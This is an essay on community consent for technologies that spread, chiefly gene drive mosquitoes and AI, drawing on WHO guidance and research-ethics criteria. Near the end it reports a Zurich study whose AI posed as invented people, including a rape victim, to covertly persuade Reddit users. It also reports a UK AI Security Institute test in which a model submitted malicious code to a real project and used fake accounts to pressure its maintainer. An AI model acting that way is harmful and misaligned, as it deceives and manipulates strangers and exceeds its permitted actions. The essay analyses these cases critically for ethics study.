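# Community consent for technologies that spread, from gene drives to AI

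## Why individual consent does not fit a technology that spreads

Community agreement is an affected community's decision, made through a procedure it accepts, to allow or refuse an activity. Some writers call it community authorisation, acceptance or consent. Researchers and public bodies seek it when an activity will reach everyone in a place regardless of who has agreed, such as releasing modified mosquitoes over a village or studying DNA that whole families share. The same question arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because a system that one organisation adopts can change the school, the language or the job market of people who never use it.

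Individual informed consent, the more familiar form of permission, is a person's voluntary agreement to have something done to them, given with knowledge of its purpose, risks and alternatives. People who object to a release often appeal to it first. In 2016 residents of Key Haven, Florida, put up "No Consent" signs against a planned trial of genetically modified mosquitoes, and almost 170,000 people signed a petition opposing it. Kolopack, Lavery and colleagues (2017), in *Informed consent in field trials of gene-drive mosquitoes*, recount the dispute and conclude that living near such a trial does not by itself make a person's individual consent necessary. The residents may still have had a serious complaint, but it did not fit the model of individual consent.

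### What individual consent does

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as A permitting B to do a certain thing to A, under a certain description of that thing. A patient who lets a surgeon remove her appendix has not let him take a kidney. Giving someone an experimental drug without consent would normally be battery, as Kolopack and colleagues point out, and consent authorises the researcher to do what would otherwise violate the person's rights. If an adult with the capacity to decide withholds consent, a substantial intervention in their body or private sphere is generally impermissible, even if physicians recommend it and other people would benefit.

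Philosophers disagree about why one lay person should be able to overrule many experts. The simplest answer is that this protects patients, who usually know and care about their own good better than doctors do. But that does not explain why a hospital must respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a life-saving transfusion. An appeal to autonomy, the power to run one's own life, explains that case but is too broad, because nobody has a right to decide every matter that affects their health. A patient who needs an organ, for example, cannot refuse to wait their turn. So consent seems to cover a domain, roughly the body and its near surroundings. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the protection weakens with distance, so touching an unwilling person's shoes is a smaller wrong than touching the person. A mosquito population over a village is far from any resident's body.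 Residents have a strong interest in it, but it is no more one resident's own than another's.

Consent of this kind also depends on three conditions. The researcher must be able to identify the person and ask them beforehand. The researcher must also be able to describe the act, since people consent to an act as it is described to them. Finally, the person must be able to refuse, so that the researcher leaves them out and continues with the others. A drug trial easily meets these conditions. The researcher can ask each volunteer directly, the consent form names the drug and the dose, and a volunteer who declines does not receive the drug.

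Individual consent is hard to apply to a mosquito release. Most release trials use males, which do not bite. They affect the wild population by competing for mates. Researchers still need individual consent when they draw blood, interview people or record a house's location, but the release itself does not target any particular person. Residents also cannot opt out individually, because the mosquitoes will not avoid one house. If each resident's refusal were binding, as it is in a clinic, one person could block the release for the whole village, including neighbours who want protection from malaria. Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, according to World Health Organization (WHO) figures cited in Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*. If refusals did not count, asking residents to sign consent forms would have no effect on whether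 the release went ahead.

Researchers and companies that release a technology that spreads still have a duty to ask, but they owe it to the community rather than to each individual. Governments do change traffic rules and ban smoking in bars without each citizen's consent, and few people think they need it, even when the change is an experiment. Singh (2019), in *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*, likewise observes that population-based research may expose competent adults to an experimental public health measure without their permission. But a research consortium or a company does not answer to residents as an elected council answers to voters, and some releases cannot be reversed the way a smoking ban can. According to the WHO guidance that Singh reviews, people in a trial site may have interests at stake even if they are not research subjects, and researchers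 owe it to them to find out their concerns and reach some form of agreement about whether the trial should proceed.

### How a gene drive spreads

A gene drive is a genetic element that carriers pass to well over half of their offspring, so it spreads through a population. An animal has two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and passes on one of them at random. If it has only one copy of an ordinary variant, about half of its offspring inherit that variant.

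Current gene drives use CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* (Noble, Adlam and colleagues, 2018) describes the mechanism. The drive contains the gene for a cutting enzyme, which a guide molecule directs to the normal version of the same site. In an animal with one drive copy and one normal copy, the enzyme cuts the normal copy and the cell repairs the break. The cell often uses the drive-bearing chromosome as a template for the repair, which copies the drive into the gap. An animal that inherited one copy then has two in the cells that form its eggs or sperm. Sometimes the cell joins the cut ends instead, which usually leaves a mutation that the guide no longer matches and makes that copy resistant to the drive.

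The arithmetic is short. Let p be the drive's share of all copies of the gene in the population, and let c be the share of carriers' normal copies that the drive converts. If the animals mate at random and the drive does them no harm, a fraction p² of them have two drive copies and pass the drive to every offspring. A fraction 2p(1 − p) have one copy and pass it to (1 + c)/2 of their offspring: half would have received it anyway, and conversion adds a share c of the other half. Adding the two groups gives the frequency one generation later:

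p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p) · (1 + c)/2 = p + c · p(1 − p)

With a conversion rate of c = 0.9, an animal that inherited one copy of the drive passes it to 95% of its offspring. That conversion rate is realistic for *Anopheles gambiae*, one of Africa's main malaria mosquitoes. *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* lists rates of 87.3 to 99.7% for three drives in that species, although some drives in fruit flies reached only 37%.

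Suppose the drive starts at a frequency of 1%. While it is rare it nearly doubles each generation, to 1.9%, 3.6%, 6.7% and 12.2%. It then rises to 21.9%, 37.3%, 58.4% and 80.2%, and reaches 94.5% in the ninth generation. For an ordinary gene that neither helps nor harms its carriers, c is zero, so p′ equals p and the gene stays at 1%, apart from chance fluctuations. The speed of spread does not depend much on conversion being complete. With complete conversion, the case that *Spatial gene drives and pushed genetic waves* (2017) models, the drive passes 90% only one generation sooner, while a drive with c = 0.5 takes fifteen generations. *Spatial structure undermines parasite suppression by gene drive cargo* (Bull, Remien and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar figure: an efficient drive in a well-mixed population nearly reaches fixation (replacing every other version of the gene) in about ten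 generations.

A drive can spread even while it harms its carriers. In the model that Noble and colleagues use, a rare drive becomes more common whenever f(1 + c) is greater than 1, where f is the carriers' reproductive success relative to normal animals. At c = 0.9, the drive spreads even if carriers leave 47% fewer offspring. Researchers can therefore use a drive to suppress the species that carries it. One such drive disrupts *doublesex*, a gene that female mosquitoes need to develop. Science News' *Who decides whether to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes?* reports that females with two broken copies can neither breed nor bite, and that whole populations in large cages at Terni, Italy, died out in 245 to 311 days.

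A drive can also spread from a small release. Noble and colleagues simulated releasing animals with a moderately efficient drive into a population of 500, and ten animals were nearly certain to establish it. When they linked five smaller populations, the drive was virtually certain to spread from the first to another if the populations exchanged about one migrant every two generations. These simulations covered drives that alter a population. A drive that shrinks a population might die out with its hosts before it reached another, and resistance should keep an altering drive from reaching every animal. Mosquitoes also tend to mate with others nearby, and Bull and colleagues note that a drive may miss isolated pockets. The figure of nine generations applies to one well-mixed population, so it is not a forecast for a whole country.

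For anyone seeking consent, the important difference is whether a release is self-limiting, meaning it fades unless repeated, or self-sustaining, meaning it persists and spreads by itself. The older technique of swamping a population with sterile males is self-limiting because the males persist for only one generation, as *Meeting Report on the Symposium “Evolutionary Applications”* (2025) notes. *Evolutionary decay and the prospects for long-term disease intervention* (2015) reports that many programmes of this kind appeared to work and then ended for lack of sustained effort or for political reasons. The need for repeated releases is a weakness in pest control, but it protects a community that changes its mind, because staff can stop the releases and the effect will fade. With a self-sustaining drive, only a refusal before the first release is sure to work, and some of the people with reason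 to refuse will live far from the release site.

### Three fields with experience of asking communities

The problem is plainest in gene drive research, where field teams have had to work out how to propose a release to a village. Much of their work is engagement, which means informing, listening to and working with people, and may or may not give those people the power to refuse. Target Malaria, a not-for-profit research consortium developing gene drives against *Anopheles gambiae*, has worked with communities in Burkina Faso, Mali and Uganda. It seeks community agreement where an intervention affects a whole community, and it starts with modified mosquitoes that carry no gene drive (Roberts and Thizy, 2022, *Articulating ethical principles guiding Target Malaria's engagement strategy*).

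Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern the collection, ownership and use of data about them, their lands and their knowledge. It starts from the premise that a person who gives a blood sample or explains a custom also discloses something about others, who have not consented. The field draws on free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), the standard by which Indigenous peoples decide, in advance and without pressure, on measures that affect them. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples adopted this standard in 2007. The philosopher Heather Widdows makes a related argument about genetics in general. According to the University of Birmingham's *New book The Connected Self*, she argues that ethics committees rely on informed consent for a job it cannot do, and that communal and public goods need recognition alongside individual ones.

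In community-based participatory research (CBPR), community members share control of the research question, the conduct of the study and the results. The main contribution of CBPR here is to involve them early. People usually receive a consent form after the design is complete, when they can accept or decline but cannot change much. Residents who join while the question is still open can change what the researchers will eventually ask them to accept. However, residents who share control of a project by sitting on its committee do not necessarily have authority to agree on behalf of everyone else.

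### How AI reaches people who did not choose it

A bystander is someone who is affected by a technology but does not use it and was not asked to consent. Individual consent works poorly even for users. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue that the consent notices on websites leave people neither informed nor in control. They add that asking every affected person is infeasible for surveillance in public spaces, smart homes, and social networks where one member's data reveals another's. Firms also reuse old data to train AI models, a purpose the original notice may never have mentioned. Data is only part of what reaches bystanders. AI's effects spread in at least four ways, and consent fails somewhat differently in each.

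An open-weight model can spread because anyone can download, copy and run its trained parameters, and the developer cannot recall the copies. At release, the developer cannot identify who will run the model or whom they will use it on. What people would be consenting to is also hard to describe, because later users can retrain their copies for other purposes.

More often the model stays where it is and somebody else uses it on the bystander. An employer ranks applicants with it, a school marks essays with it, or a visitor's phone records and transcribes a conversation. Individual consent comes closest to working in these cases, because the employer, for example, can identify the applicant and describe the ranking. But the applicant usually can't refuse freely, since declining may mean losing the chance of the job. Consent is harder to get from a passer-by in front of a doorbell camera, because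 the camera's owner has no practical way to ask.

AI can also change an environment that people share. A translator who has never used a chatbot still has to live on what customers will pay once machine translation is cheap. Speakers of a small language may find that much of the new text in it comes from machines and includes their errors. These changes result from many separate uses of AI, none aimed at the translator or the speakers, so there is no single act that someone could describe to them and they could decline. Of the AI cases, this one is the most similar to a change in a mosquito population.

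AI agents carry out tasks by sending messages, filling in forms or operating other software, and they may affect strangers directly. An agent that bargains or complains for its user deals with people who have not agreed to deal with it. These people can be identified, but often only after the agent has contacted them. They can refuse only if they know an agent is involved and have a way to end the exchange.

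| Technology or effect | How it spreads | Persistence | Reversibility | Border crossing | Opt-out for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterile male mosquitoes | Staff release them again and again | One generation | High: the releases stop | Slight, close to a border | None, though the community can end the releases |
| Gene drive mosquitoes | Mating and migration | Many generations, unless resistance or local die-out ends it | Low: nobody can collect the insects again | Likely where insects migrate | None |
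| Shared genetic data | Relatives share DNA; holders copy files | As long as anyone keeps the data | Partial: deletion does not reach copies or past findings | Common, with relatives and files | Rare for relatives of the donor |
| AI: copies of the model | Downloading and further copying | As long as anyone keeps a copy | Low: the developer cannot recall copies | Immediate | None |
| AI: use by others | Employers, schools and device owners adopt it | While they use it; records may last longer | Fairly high: the adopter can stop, but past decisions may stand | Depends on the adopter and the supplier | Sometimes, often at a cost |
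| AI: change to a shared environment | Many people's separate uses add up | May outlast the system | Low and slow: no single party controls it | Common, with languages and markets | None |
| AI: agents acting on strangers | Users send agents to act by message, phone or web | Each act is brief; its results may last | Mixed: the operator can stop the agent but perhaps not undo the act | Easy | Only for those who know and can break off |

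The AI rows differ in how easily the effects can be reversed. A school's AI marking system is more like sterile mosquitoes than a gene drive, because the school can stop using it and most of the effect then fades. Copied models and changed environments are closer to a gene drive. Anyone seeking a community's agreement to "AI" should therefore say which of these effects the agreement would cover.

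### Where the analogy is weak

Once gene drive insects are released, they spread without any further decision from anyone. Most AI effects spread because people and firms choose to adopt a system, and somebody could have declined each time. In this respect, AI is closer to an ordinary gene with a selective advantage than to a gene drive. Such a gene spreads because it helps its carriers survive or reproduce, while a drive can spread even when it harms them. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* (Quemada, 2022) explains that before gene drives, a selective advantage was the only way to make an engineered gene common in a wild population.

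Engineered crops may be a better precedent than gene drives for much of AI. They spread through farmers' choices and governments' approvals, and by 2018 farmers in 26 countries were growing them on 192 million hectares. In Argentina they accounted for 99% of the soybean area. In the European Union, Quemada found that only Spain and Portugal grew any, and those two grew a single type of maize. A whole region could stay out, which a country next to a gene drive release could not count on doing. But the crops still affected farmers who had not chosen to plant them. Insect-resistant varieties benefited these farmers by reducing their exposure to pesticides.

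One party's adoption of an AI system does not mean that others have consented to it. An employer that buys a screening system, for example, decides for its applicants. Adoption can also become hard to resist when a firm has to use a system because its competitors do. The firm then has little real choice, and the system's spread begins to resemble that of a gene drive. How often this happens is an empirical question that the comparison with mosquitoes cannot answer.

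Consent to a mosquito strain is also more specific than consent to an AI model. Researchers can say which gene they have altered and in which species. An AI developer cannot describe a model as precisely, because the developer keeps updating it and customers use it for thousands of different purposes. Consent is harder for AI in that respect, but easier where a company runs the model on its own servers, because the company can alter it or switch it off.

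Practical experience with gene drives is also more limited than the amount of writing about them might suggest. No gene drive mosquito has yet been released into the wild. Think Global Health reported in 2026 that drives were still being tested in containment and that nobody had released them in Africa. The figures for their spread come from models and cage experiments, and no community has yet had to live with its decision on a self-sustaining release. Target Malaria's field work has involved only preparation and mosquitoes without a drive. Although the project had local approval, the authorities in Burkina Faso ordered it to suspend its activities in August 2025 after a small release of non-drive mosquitoes. The consortium continues to work in Uganda, also with non-drive strains, and has no release planned.

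## Working out who is owed which kind of permission

Before a project team approaches a community, it has to work out what kind of permission it owes each person its work will affect. A villager who gives a blood sample has a different claim from a neighbour who only lives within range of the released mosquitoes, and neither can approve the release on the government's behalf. A team that overlooks some of its research subjects leaves them without the protections of research ethics. Treating everybody as a subject is also a mistake, because the team then collects signatures that cannot affect the release.

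### The three levels in the WHO guidance

WHO's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) separates three kinds of permission. Individual informed consent protects research subjects. Community authorisation, WHO's term for community agreement, covers people who are not subjects but whom the trial may affect. Government permission covers the release as a whole. A team may need all three, and none replaces another. In 2025, for example, the authorities in Burkina Faso halted Target Malaria's work even though the project had local approval.

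| Connection with the trial | Permission the team needs |
|---|---|
| Gives blood or other clinical data | That person's informed consent |
| Answers a survey or interview for the research | That person's informed consent |
| Lets researchers trap mosquitoes at home and record the exact location | Consent of the head of household or a delegate, unless an ethics committee waives it |
| Lives in the release area but supplies no data | Community authorisation |
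| Governs the territory | A formal permit |

WHO considers consent from one household member more appropriate than consent from everyone for a mosquito trap, because the trap's GPS position identifies a house rather than a person. It thinks an ethics committee might accept spoken consent because the risk is so low. Singh traces the practice of one person consenting for a household to the Roman *paterfamilias*, who had complete authority over his extended family, and adds that today's head of household need not be a man. One person's agreement is probably enough for a mosquito trap, but it would be a poor model for anything riskier because it can hide disagreement within the home.

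Community authorisation is harder to define. WHO requires that affected people have a "voice", meaning they can raise concerns, receive replies to those particular concerns and accept the replies as satisfactory. But there may be no single moment at which a community authorises a trial. A village can have a council, a chief, elders and a farmers' association, each with some authority, and authorisation may consist of accumulated endorsements, cooperation and an absence of active opposition. In the end, WHO expects the researchers to judge whether they have been diligent enough and whether there is a general will to proceed. This is a serious weakness in the scheme, because the party that wants permission decides whether it has obtained it.

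The 2021 text revises the *Guidance Framework for Testing of Genetically Modified Mosquitoes*, which appeared in 2014. The treatment of individual consent has hardly changed. Both editions use the same four criteria for identifying research subjects, and both conclude that living near a release is not sufficient grounds for requiring anyone's individual consent. The differences lie mostly in what researchers owe the community:

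- In 2014 community engagement was to begin in Phase 2, the confined field trials. The 2021 edition moves it to Phase 1, while the work is still in the laboratory.
- The 2021 passage on voice ends with a condition that the matching passage of 2014 lacks: research should not continue until the community has authorised it.
- The 2014 text acknowledged that environmental risks do not suit procedures that assume people can opt out. The matching passage in the new edition leaves this out.
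- The new edition discusses free, prior and informed consent, the standard for Indigenous peoples, and doubts that it is the right framework for mosquito releases.

The two editions also differ in standing. The 2014 *Guidance Framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* did not represent the views of WHO, which had commissioned it jointly with an American foundation, according to the abstract on the British government's website. The second edition has a foreword by WHO's chief scientist.

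An addition in 2021 makes the reasoning less clear, because WHO now gives two different justifications for running field trials without individual consent. One is that obtaining consent is impracticable, and the other is that nobody's consent is required where researchers collect no data from people. Practicability matters only if residents are research subjects, because otherwise there is no consent to waive. For research subjects, impracticability is only one of several conditions that a waiver must meet.

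### Four criteria for a research subject

The criteria in both editions come from work on cluster randomised trials, which assign whole villages, schools or hospitals, instead of individuals, to receive an intervention or not. McRae, Weijer and colleagues (2011), in *Who is the research subject in cluster randomized trials in health research?*, define a research subject as someone "whose interests may be compromised as a result of interventions in a research study". They then give four criteria, any one of which is enough:

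1. an investigator intervenes directly on the person;
2. an investigator deliberately intervenes on the person by manipulating their environment;
3. an investigator interacts with the person in order to collect data;
4. an investigator obtains identifiable private information about the person in order to collect data.

The environment criterion matters most for a technology that spreads, but it is also the least clear. It comes from the Common Rule, the US federal regulations on research with human subjects, which count manipulations of a person's environment as interventions. Read literally, that would cover almost everyone. McRae and colleagues point out that the Large Hadron Collider manipulates the environment for research, and ask whether the citizens of France and Switzerland are therefore its subjects. They think the regulators of the 1970s had much narrower cases in mind, such as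 studies that shut volunteers in simulated fallout shelters and varied the crowding, air and water. McRae and colleagues therefore require that the manipulation be designed to affect the person directly.

Their examples show who counts as a research subject. COMMIT, a trial of anti-smoking campaigns, grouped 22 North American communities of 50,000 to 250,000 people into pairs and ran a four-year campaign in one community from each pair. All residents of the campaign communities were subjects because the campaign was meant to change their behavior. In the comparison communities, only people who answered surveys were subjects. In a trial that trains doctors to prescribe better, the doctors are subjects, but their patients are subjects only if researchers interact with them or use their identifiable records. The doctors still have to act in each patient's interest, so the study does not put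 the patients at risk.

Research subjects are not always asked for consent, and McRae and colleagues expect many public health trials to qualify for a waiver. Even then, only people who meet the definition of a subject are entitled to have an ethics committee weigh the study's risks and benefits to them.

### The dispute over people who live near a release

Kolopack and colleagues conclude from these criteria that living near a release does not make someone a research subject. The researchers do not administer anything to residents and, on this view, do not deliberately intervene on them through the environment, since the males that most trials release do not bite. Individual consent may still be necessary in three cases: blood tests and other clinical data, surveys, and visits to a home or property to release or collect mosquitoes when researchers record its location. Kolopack and colleagues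 suggest that even in the last case, the need for consent may have more to do with courtesy, privacy and trespass law than with protecting research subjects.

Kolopack and colleagues object to asking everyone else for consent, partly because the logistics might stop important research. They also argue that a blanket requirement would misrepresent what consent is for and set a bad precedent. Regulators had already insisted on household consent for some early releases of biologically modified mosquitoes, and they worry that funders and agencies will require consent because it is familiar, whether or not it is appropriate.

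The journalist Zahra Moloo took the opposite view in Project Syndicate in 2018, shortly before Target Malaria's first release of modified mosquitoes in Burkina Faso. The consortium had said that getting consent from every person affected was not logistically possible. Moloo replied that this difficulty is a reason to ask, because it comes from the number of people the technology reaches, and those people ought to have agreed to something with uncertain effects on their health and surroundings. She added that mosquitoes can travel hundreds of miles on winds 40 to 290 metres above the ground, so the consortium would have to ask people far beyond the release villages.

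Moloo had also made two trips to the area. In the centre of Bana, one of the release villages, people with political authority knew about the project and were hostile to her. On the outskirts, people spoke more freely but knew much less, and what they knew came only from Target Malaria. Authorities in the nearby village of Nasso had met the consortium but still had questions about harmful effects. She does not report how many people she interviewed or how she chose them, and two activists accompanied her on the first trip, so we can't tell from her account what most residents thought. But activists quoted in Health Policy Watch's *African Experts Welcome WHO Guidance on Ethics, Standards, and Governance* made a similar complaint, that the relevant communities had not given full informed consent.

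Moloo is right that the number of people affected does not by itself excuse a team from asking them. But individual consent faces another obstacle, which is that no household can opt out of a release alone. Most of Moloo's findings, such as poorly informed residents on the outskirts and people in a neighbouring village whose questions went unanswered, suggest that the community had not properly agreed. Individual signatures would not fix those failings, but a better collective procedure could.

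The position of Kolopack and colleagues also has a weak point in its criteria. The criterion that males do not bite is reasonable for a small trial of sterile males, but a gene drive passes to daughters, which do bite. The purpose of a trial can also change. Early releases measure what happens to the mosquitoes, while later ones measure whether fewer people fall ill. By then, the researchers are changing residents' surroundings in order to change their health.

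McRae, Weijer and colleagues (2011), in *When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?*, discuss a trial of a new insecticide against malaria in rural Pakistan. The trial covered 180 square kilometres in nine sectors, each with about 2,000 people in 400 homes. In the sectors that received the insecticide, teams sprayed all living quarters, storerooms and animal sheds. McRae and colleagues count all residents of the study area as research subjects, because the researchers deliberately intervened on them through their environment. Spraying a bedroom is more direct than releasing insects outdoors, but both act on residents through their environment, with much the same aim. So the claim that neighbours are not subjects is convincing for early mosquito trials but doubtful for late ones.

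Counting the neighbours as subjects would give a committee a duty to judge the risk to them, and for a self-sustaining release that judgement could decide whether the trial goes ahead. It would not give each neighbour a veto. In Pakistan, a person who refused to have their home sprayed could not have avoided all the other treated buildings, so refusal would have been meaningless. McRae and colleagues think an ethics committee could have waived consent for the spraying, but not for the blood tests, which people could refuse.

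### When researchers may proceed without consent

The usual international standard comes from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which WHO and UNESCO set up together. Under its 2016 guidelines, as Singh quotes them, a research ethics committee may waive or modify consent if:

- the research would not be feasible or practicable without the waiver;
- it has important social value;
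- it poses no more than minimal risk to participants.

All three conditions must hold, and researchers need the committee's explicit approval beforehand. The Common Rule, as it stood in 2011, was similar, though it did not mention social value. It also required that the waiver not harm subjects' rights and welfare, and that researchers give them relevant information afterwards where appropriate. It defined minimal risk as harm or discomfort no greater than people face in daily life or routine examinations.

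For McRae and colleagues, the limit on risk matters most morally. Research puts some people at risk for the benefit of others, and consent helps to justify this because it lets subjects adopt the study's aims as their own. They hold that a study with more than minimal risk uses people merely as a means if it lacks their consent, and so cannot ethically proceed. The Pakistani trial met the limit because indoor spraying was already the country's main defence against malaria, and WHO had recommended the insecticide after earlier safety tests. A first release of a self-sustaining gene drive would have no such record. Singh considers Phase 2 mosquito trials to involve minimal risk, but he does not argue the point at length, and it would be much harder to establish for a drive that nobody could withdraw after release.

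Singh's main contribution is to compare five kinds of research that go ahead without everyone's consent. He recommends three of them as models for gene drive trials, at least in part:

- *Releases of mosquitoes carrying Wolbachia*, a bacterium that hinders dengue. Teams engaged communities first and then sought household consent in some places but not in others.
- *Cluster randomised trials.* In the Pakistani trial, village elders gave permission, which Singh thinks may be an acceptable substitute for individual consent. In Thibela TB, a South African trial of preventive tuberculosis treatment with more than 78,000 participants, researchers both asked individuals and engaged the mining communities intensively.
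- *Pragmatic clinical trials*, which compare treatments already in use in ordinary care. Researchers generally ask the patients they treat or whose data they collect. They do not ask people whom the trial affects only indirectly, and Singh compares these people to the neighbours of a release.

Political scientists have run experiments on voters since at least the 1920s, when one researcher sent information and encouragement to vote to randomly chosen districts of Chicago. The subjects usually do not know they are in a study, and some experimenters pose as interest groups that do not exist. The risk to each voter is small, but a changed election result affects everyone. An experiment in Montana in 2014 caused a public outcry. Cloud seeding scatters particles such as silver iodide to produce rain or weaken storms. Seeding against hail may reduce rainfall on somebody's crops, yet these experimenters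 have also typically neither consulted the people below nor asked their permission.

Singh rejects these two because they lack community engagement. He does not object to the missing individual consent in itself, since some of the models he recommends lack it too. He judges each practice by whether it protects people, increases their benefits, creates legitimacy and shares responsibility. This is a sensible test of procedure, but it ignores differences in stakes. Pragmatic trials use treatments that doctors already prescribe, and the insecticide in Pakistan had a half-life of about six months. These precedents show that researchers can properly work without everyone's consent when the risk is familiar or the effect wears off, but they give much less support to a release whose risk is unfamiliar and whose effect lasts.

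### The exception for emergency research

The United States allows one kind of research above minimal risk without consent. Since 1996, a Food and Drug Administration rule has let doctors test treatments on patients in life-threatening emergencies who cannot consent, when there is no time to find a relative to decide for them. Existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the study must offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit. In place of prior consent, the researchers must consult representatives of the communities where the study will take place and from which its patients will come. They must also publicly disclose the plans and risks before the study starts, and the results after it ends.

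Consultation under this rule gives the community no veto, because the ethics board makes the decision. The rule also sets no minimum number of people who must be consulted and no share of them who must approve, so a sponsor can comply after hearing from a small part of a city.

Some trials have let people opt out in advance. In the mid-2000s Northfield Laboratories tested PolyHeme, a blood substitute, on severely injured patients in American cities, and residents who did not want it could ask for a bracelet that told medical staff to leave them out. The bracelet preserved an individual right to refuse, but only for people who had heard about the trial, asked for a bracelet and were wearing it when the ambulance came.

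The emergency rule is the closest legal precedent for replacing individual consent with a duty to consult a community, but two of its features do not carry over to mosquitoes. Residents cannot opt out of exposure to the insects the way people can opt out of emergency research by wearing a bracelet. The rule also requires a prospect of direct benefit to the patient, and an early release too small to reduce malaria does not offer residents that benefit.

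### Two AI cases

The most discussed AI case took place on Reddit. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a forum with about 3.8 million members. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. The team posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that hid their use of AI. In some comments, the AI posed as invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

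The experiment compared three kinds of AI comment. Generic comments responded only to the post. Personalised comments also drew on the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had inferred from their posting history. The third kind came from a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the draft paper, reported that the AI comments persuaded people three to six times as often as human comments. In one prompt, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

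By the criteria of McRae and colleagues, this is a much easier case than a mosquito release. The users who received the comments were research subjects, since the researchers intervened on them directly and interacted with them to collect data. It is less clear whether the profiling also obtained "identifiable private information", because the posts were public and most users write under pseudonyms. Other people who read the threads are harder to classify, and they resemble the neighbours of a mosquito release. The experiment changed their environment too, but the comments were not aimed at them and the researchers did not measure whether the comments changed their minds.

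Since the users were subjects, the study needed either their consent or a proper waiver. The argument for a waiver was that people may respond differently if they know they are debating a machine, and that understanding AI persuasion has considerable social value. But medical trials raise the same concern about disclosure, and McRae and colleagues would require compelling evidence that full disclosure would ruin the results. Even then, they would rather withhold particular details than abandon consent. It is also doubtful that the risk was minimal when a machine posing as a rape victim was arguing with strangers about topics that might be painful to them.

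An ethics committee at the university reviewed the project in April 2024 but did not settle these matters. It called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and the team told the moderators only after it had finished collecting data.

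The moderators told the forum about the study in April 2025 and filed a complaint. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but at first declined to block publication because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university announced a stricter review process that would include coordinating with online communities before an experiment. This coordination adds something like WHO's community level. The forum already had rules and recognised representatives, so the team could have asked both the community and, at least afterwards, the individual users. The study belongs with the covert political experiments that Singh rejected.

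The criteria fit a case from July 2026 less well. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model with internet access submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported the incident that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The maintainer fits the general definition of a research subject, someone whose interests a study put at risk, but the four criteria depend on an investigator choosing whom to approach. A team cannot ask permission from strangers it does not expect its system to contact, so its duty to them is to keep the test contained.

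## Drawing the boundary of the affected community

WHO requires a community to authorise a mosquito release but does not define the community's boundary. Someone has to draw that boundary before the community can be asked, and where they draw it can determine whether the community agrees. A team that met resistance in one hamlet could get agreement by drawing the boundary to exclude that hamlet.

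### Communities, stakeholders and publics

Many gene drive researchers start from a division in the National Academies' *Engaging Communities, Stakeholders, and Publics* (2016), a chapter of an American report on gene drives. It sorts people by how near they live to a project and what interest they have in it:

- *Communities* are people who live so close to where a trial or release might happen that it would affect them directly.
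- *Stakeholders* have a professional or personal interest strong enough to justify engaging them, wherever they live.
- *Publics* lack such a direct connection, but have hopes, fears and values that can contribute to a democratic decision.

One person can belong to several of these groups. A malaria nurse who lives in a release village, for example, is both a community member and a stakeholder.

The report's committee considered a narrower definition of a community as people who share identified risks from the research. It preferred nearness because a definition based on risk can exclude close neighbours, depending on how the risks are defined. In one of its examples, mice carrying a gene drive are released on an inhabited island to protect the eggs of native birds. If the islanders could not prove that they shared an identified risk, they might not count as a community, even though the mice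 lived among them. Defining the community by nearness includes the islanders, but the committee left open whether the team should also engage people on the next island or the mainland, tourists, or the taxpayers who funded the research.

The National Academies also thought it less important to decide who is a community member than to remember that different groups need different kinds of engagement. That is sensible if the team is only offering information and discussion. But who counts as a community member matters a great deal when a release requires agreement, because community members can refuse it, while stakeholders and publics can only comment.

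### The flight-range rule

*Procedural legitimacy* (Sykes, Bigirwenkya and colleagues, *Malaria Journal*, 2024) uses a version of this definition that measures nearness biologically. A community includes people who live within a biologically relevant distance of the site, such as the flight distance of the target insect, and who therefore have tangible and immediate interests in the project. An entomologist can measure how far a mosquito flies without knowing who supports the release, so this rule makes it harder for the team to leave out its critics.

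The rule works best when the effect of a release does not outlast the released insects. Suppose a mosquito travels at most 5 kilometres in its life. A release of sterile males then affects people within 5 kilometres. If the insects are fertile and each generation travels the full distance outwards, their descendants could be 50 kilometres away after ten generations, and the circle would cover a hundred times the area. This is an upper limit for that flight distance, because mosquitoes do not all fly in a straight line. Even so, the flight range of one insect is the wrong measure for a self-sustaining release, so the team would have to rely on an untested forecast of how far the drive will spread.

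The boundary also depends on the species. *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads dengue, has a limited range. Sykes and colleagues note that even Wolbachia, which is self-sustaining, spreads rather slowly in this species. They expect a gene drive in *Anopheles* mosquitoes to travel much faster and further, possibly across national borders. The dengue projects that communities agreed to are therefore only a limited guide to where to draw the boundary for a gene drive against malaria.

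### How Target Malaria replaced a definition with questions

Target Malaria developed its first agreement procedure for mosquito collections and for the sterile males it released in Burkina Faso. It had worked with the release village for more than five years beforehand. In 2020 it decided to review the procedure. People directly involved had praised the procedure, but outside observers questioned the legitimacy of the group that had decided on the village's behalf. The consortium also doubted that it could spend as much time on each village if it had to work in many more.

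Target Malaria organised a workshop for experts from 30 organisations with the Kenya Medical Research Institute and the Pan African Mosquito Control Association. *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* (Thizy, Pare Toe and colleagues, 2021) reports that the participants could not agree on how to define a community. Nobody yet knew how far or how fast a gene drive would spread. If it spread far enough, the people it reached might have no interests, culture or form of government in common, and it would be odd to call them one community.

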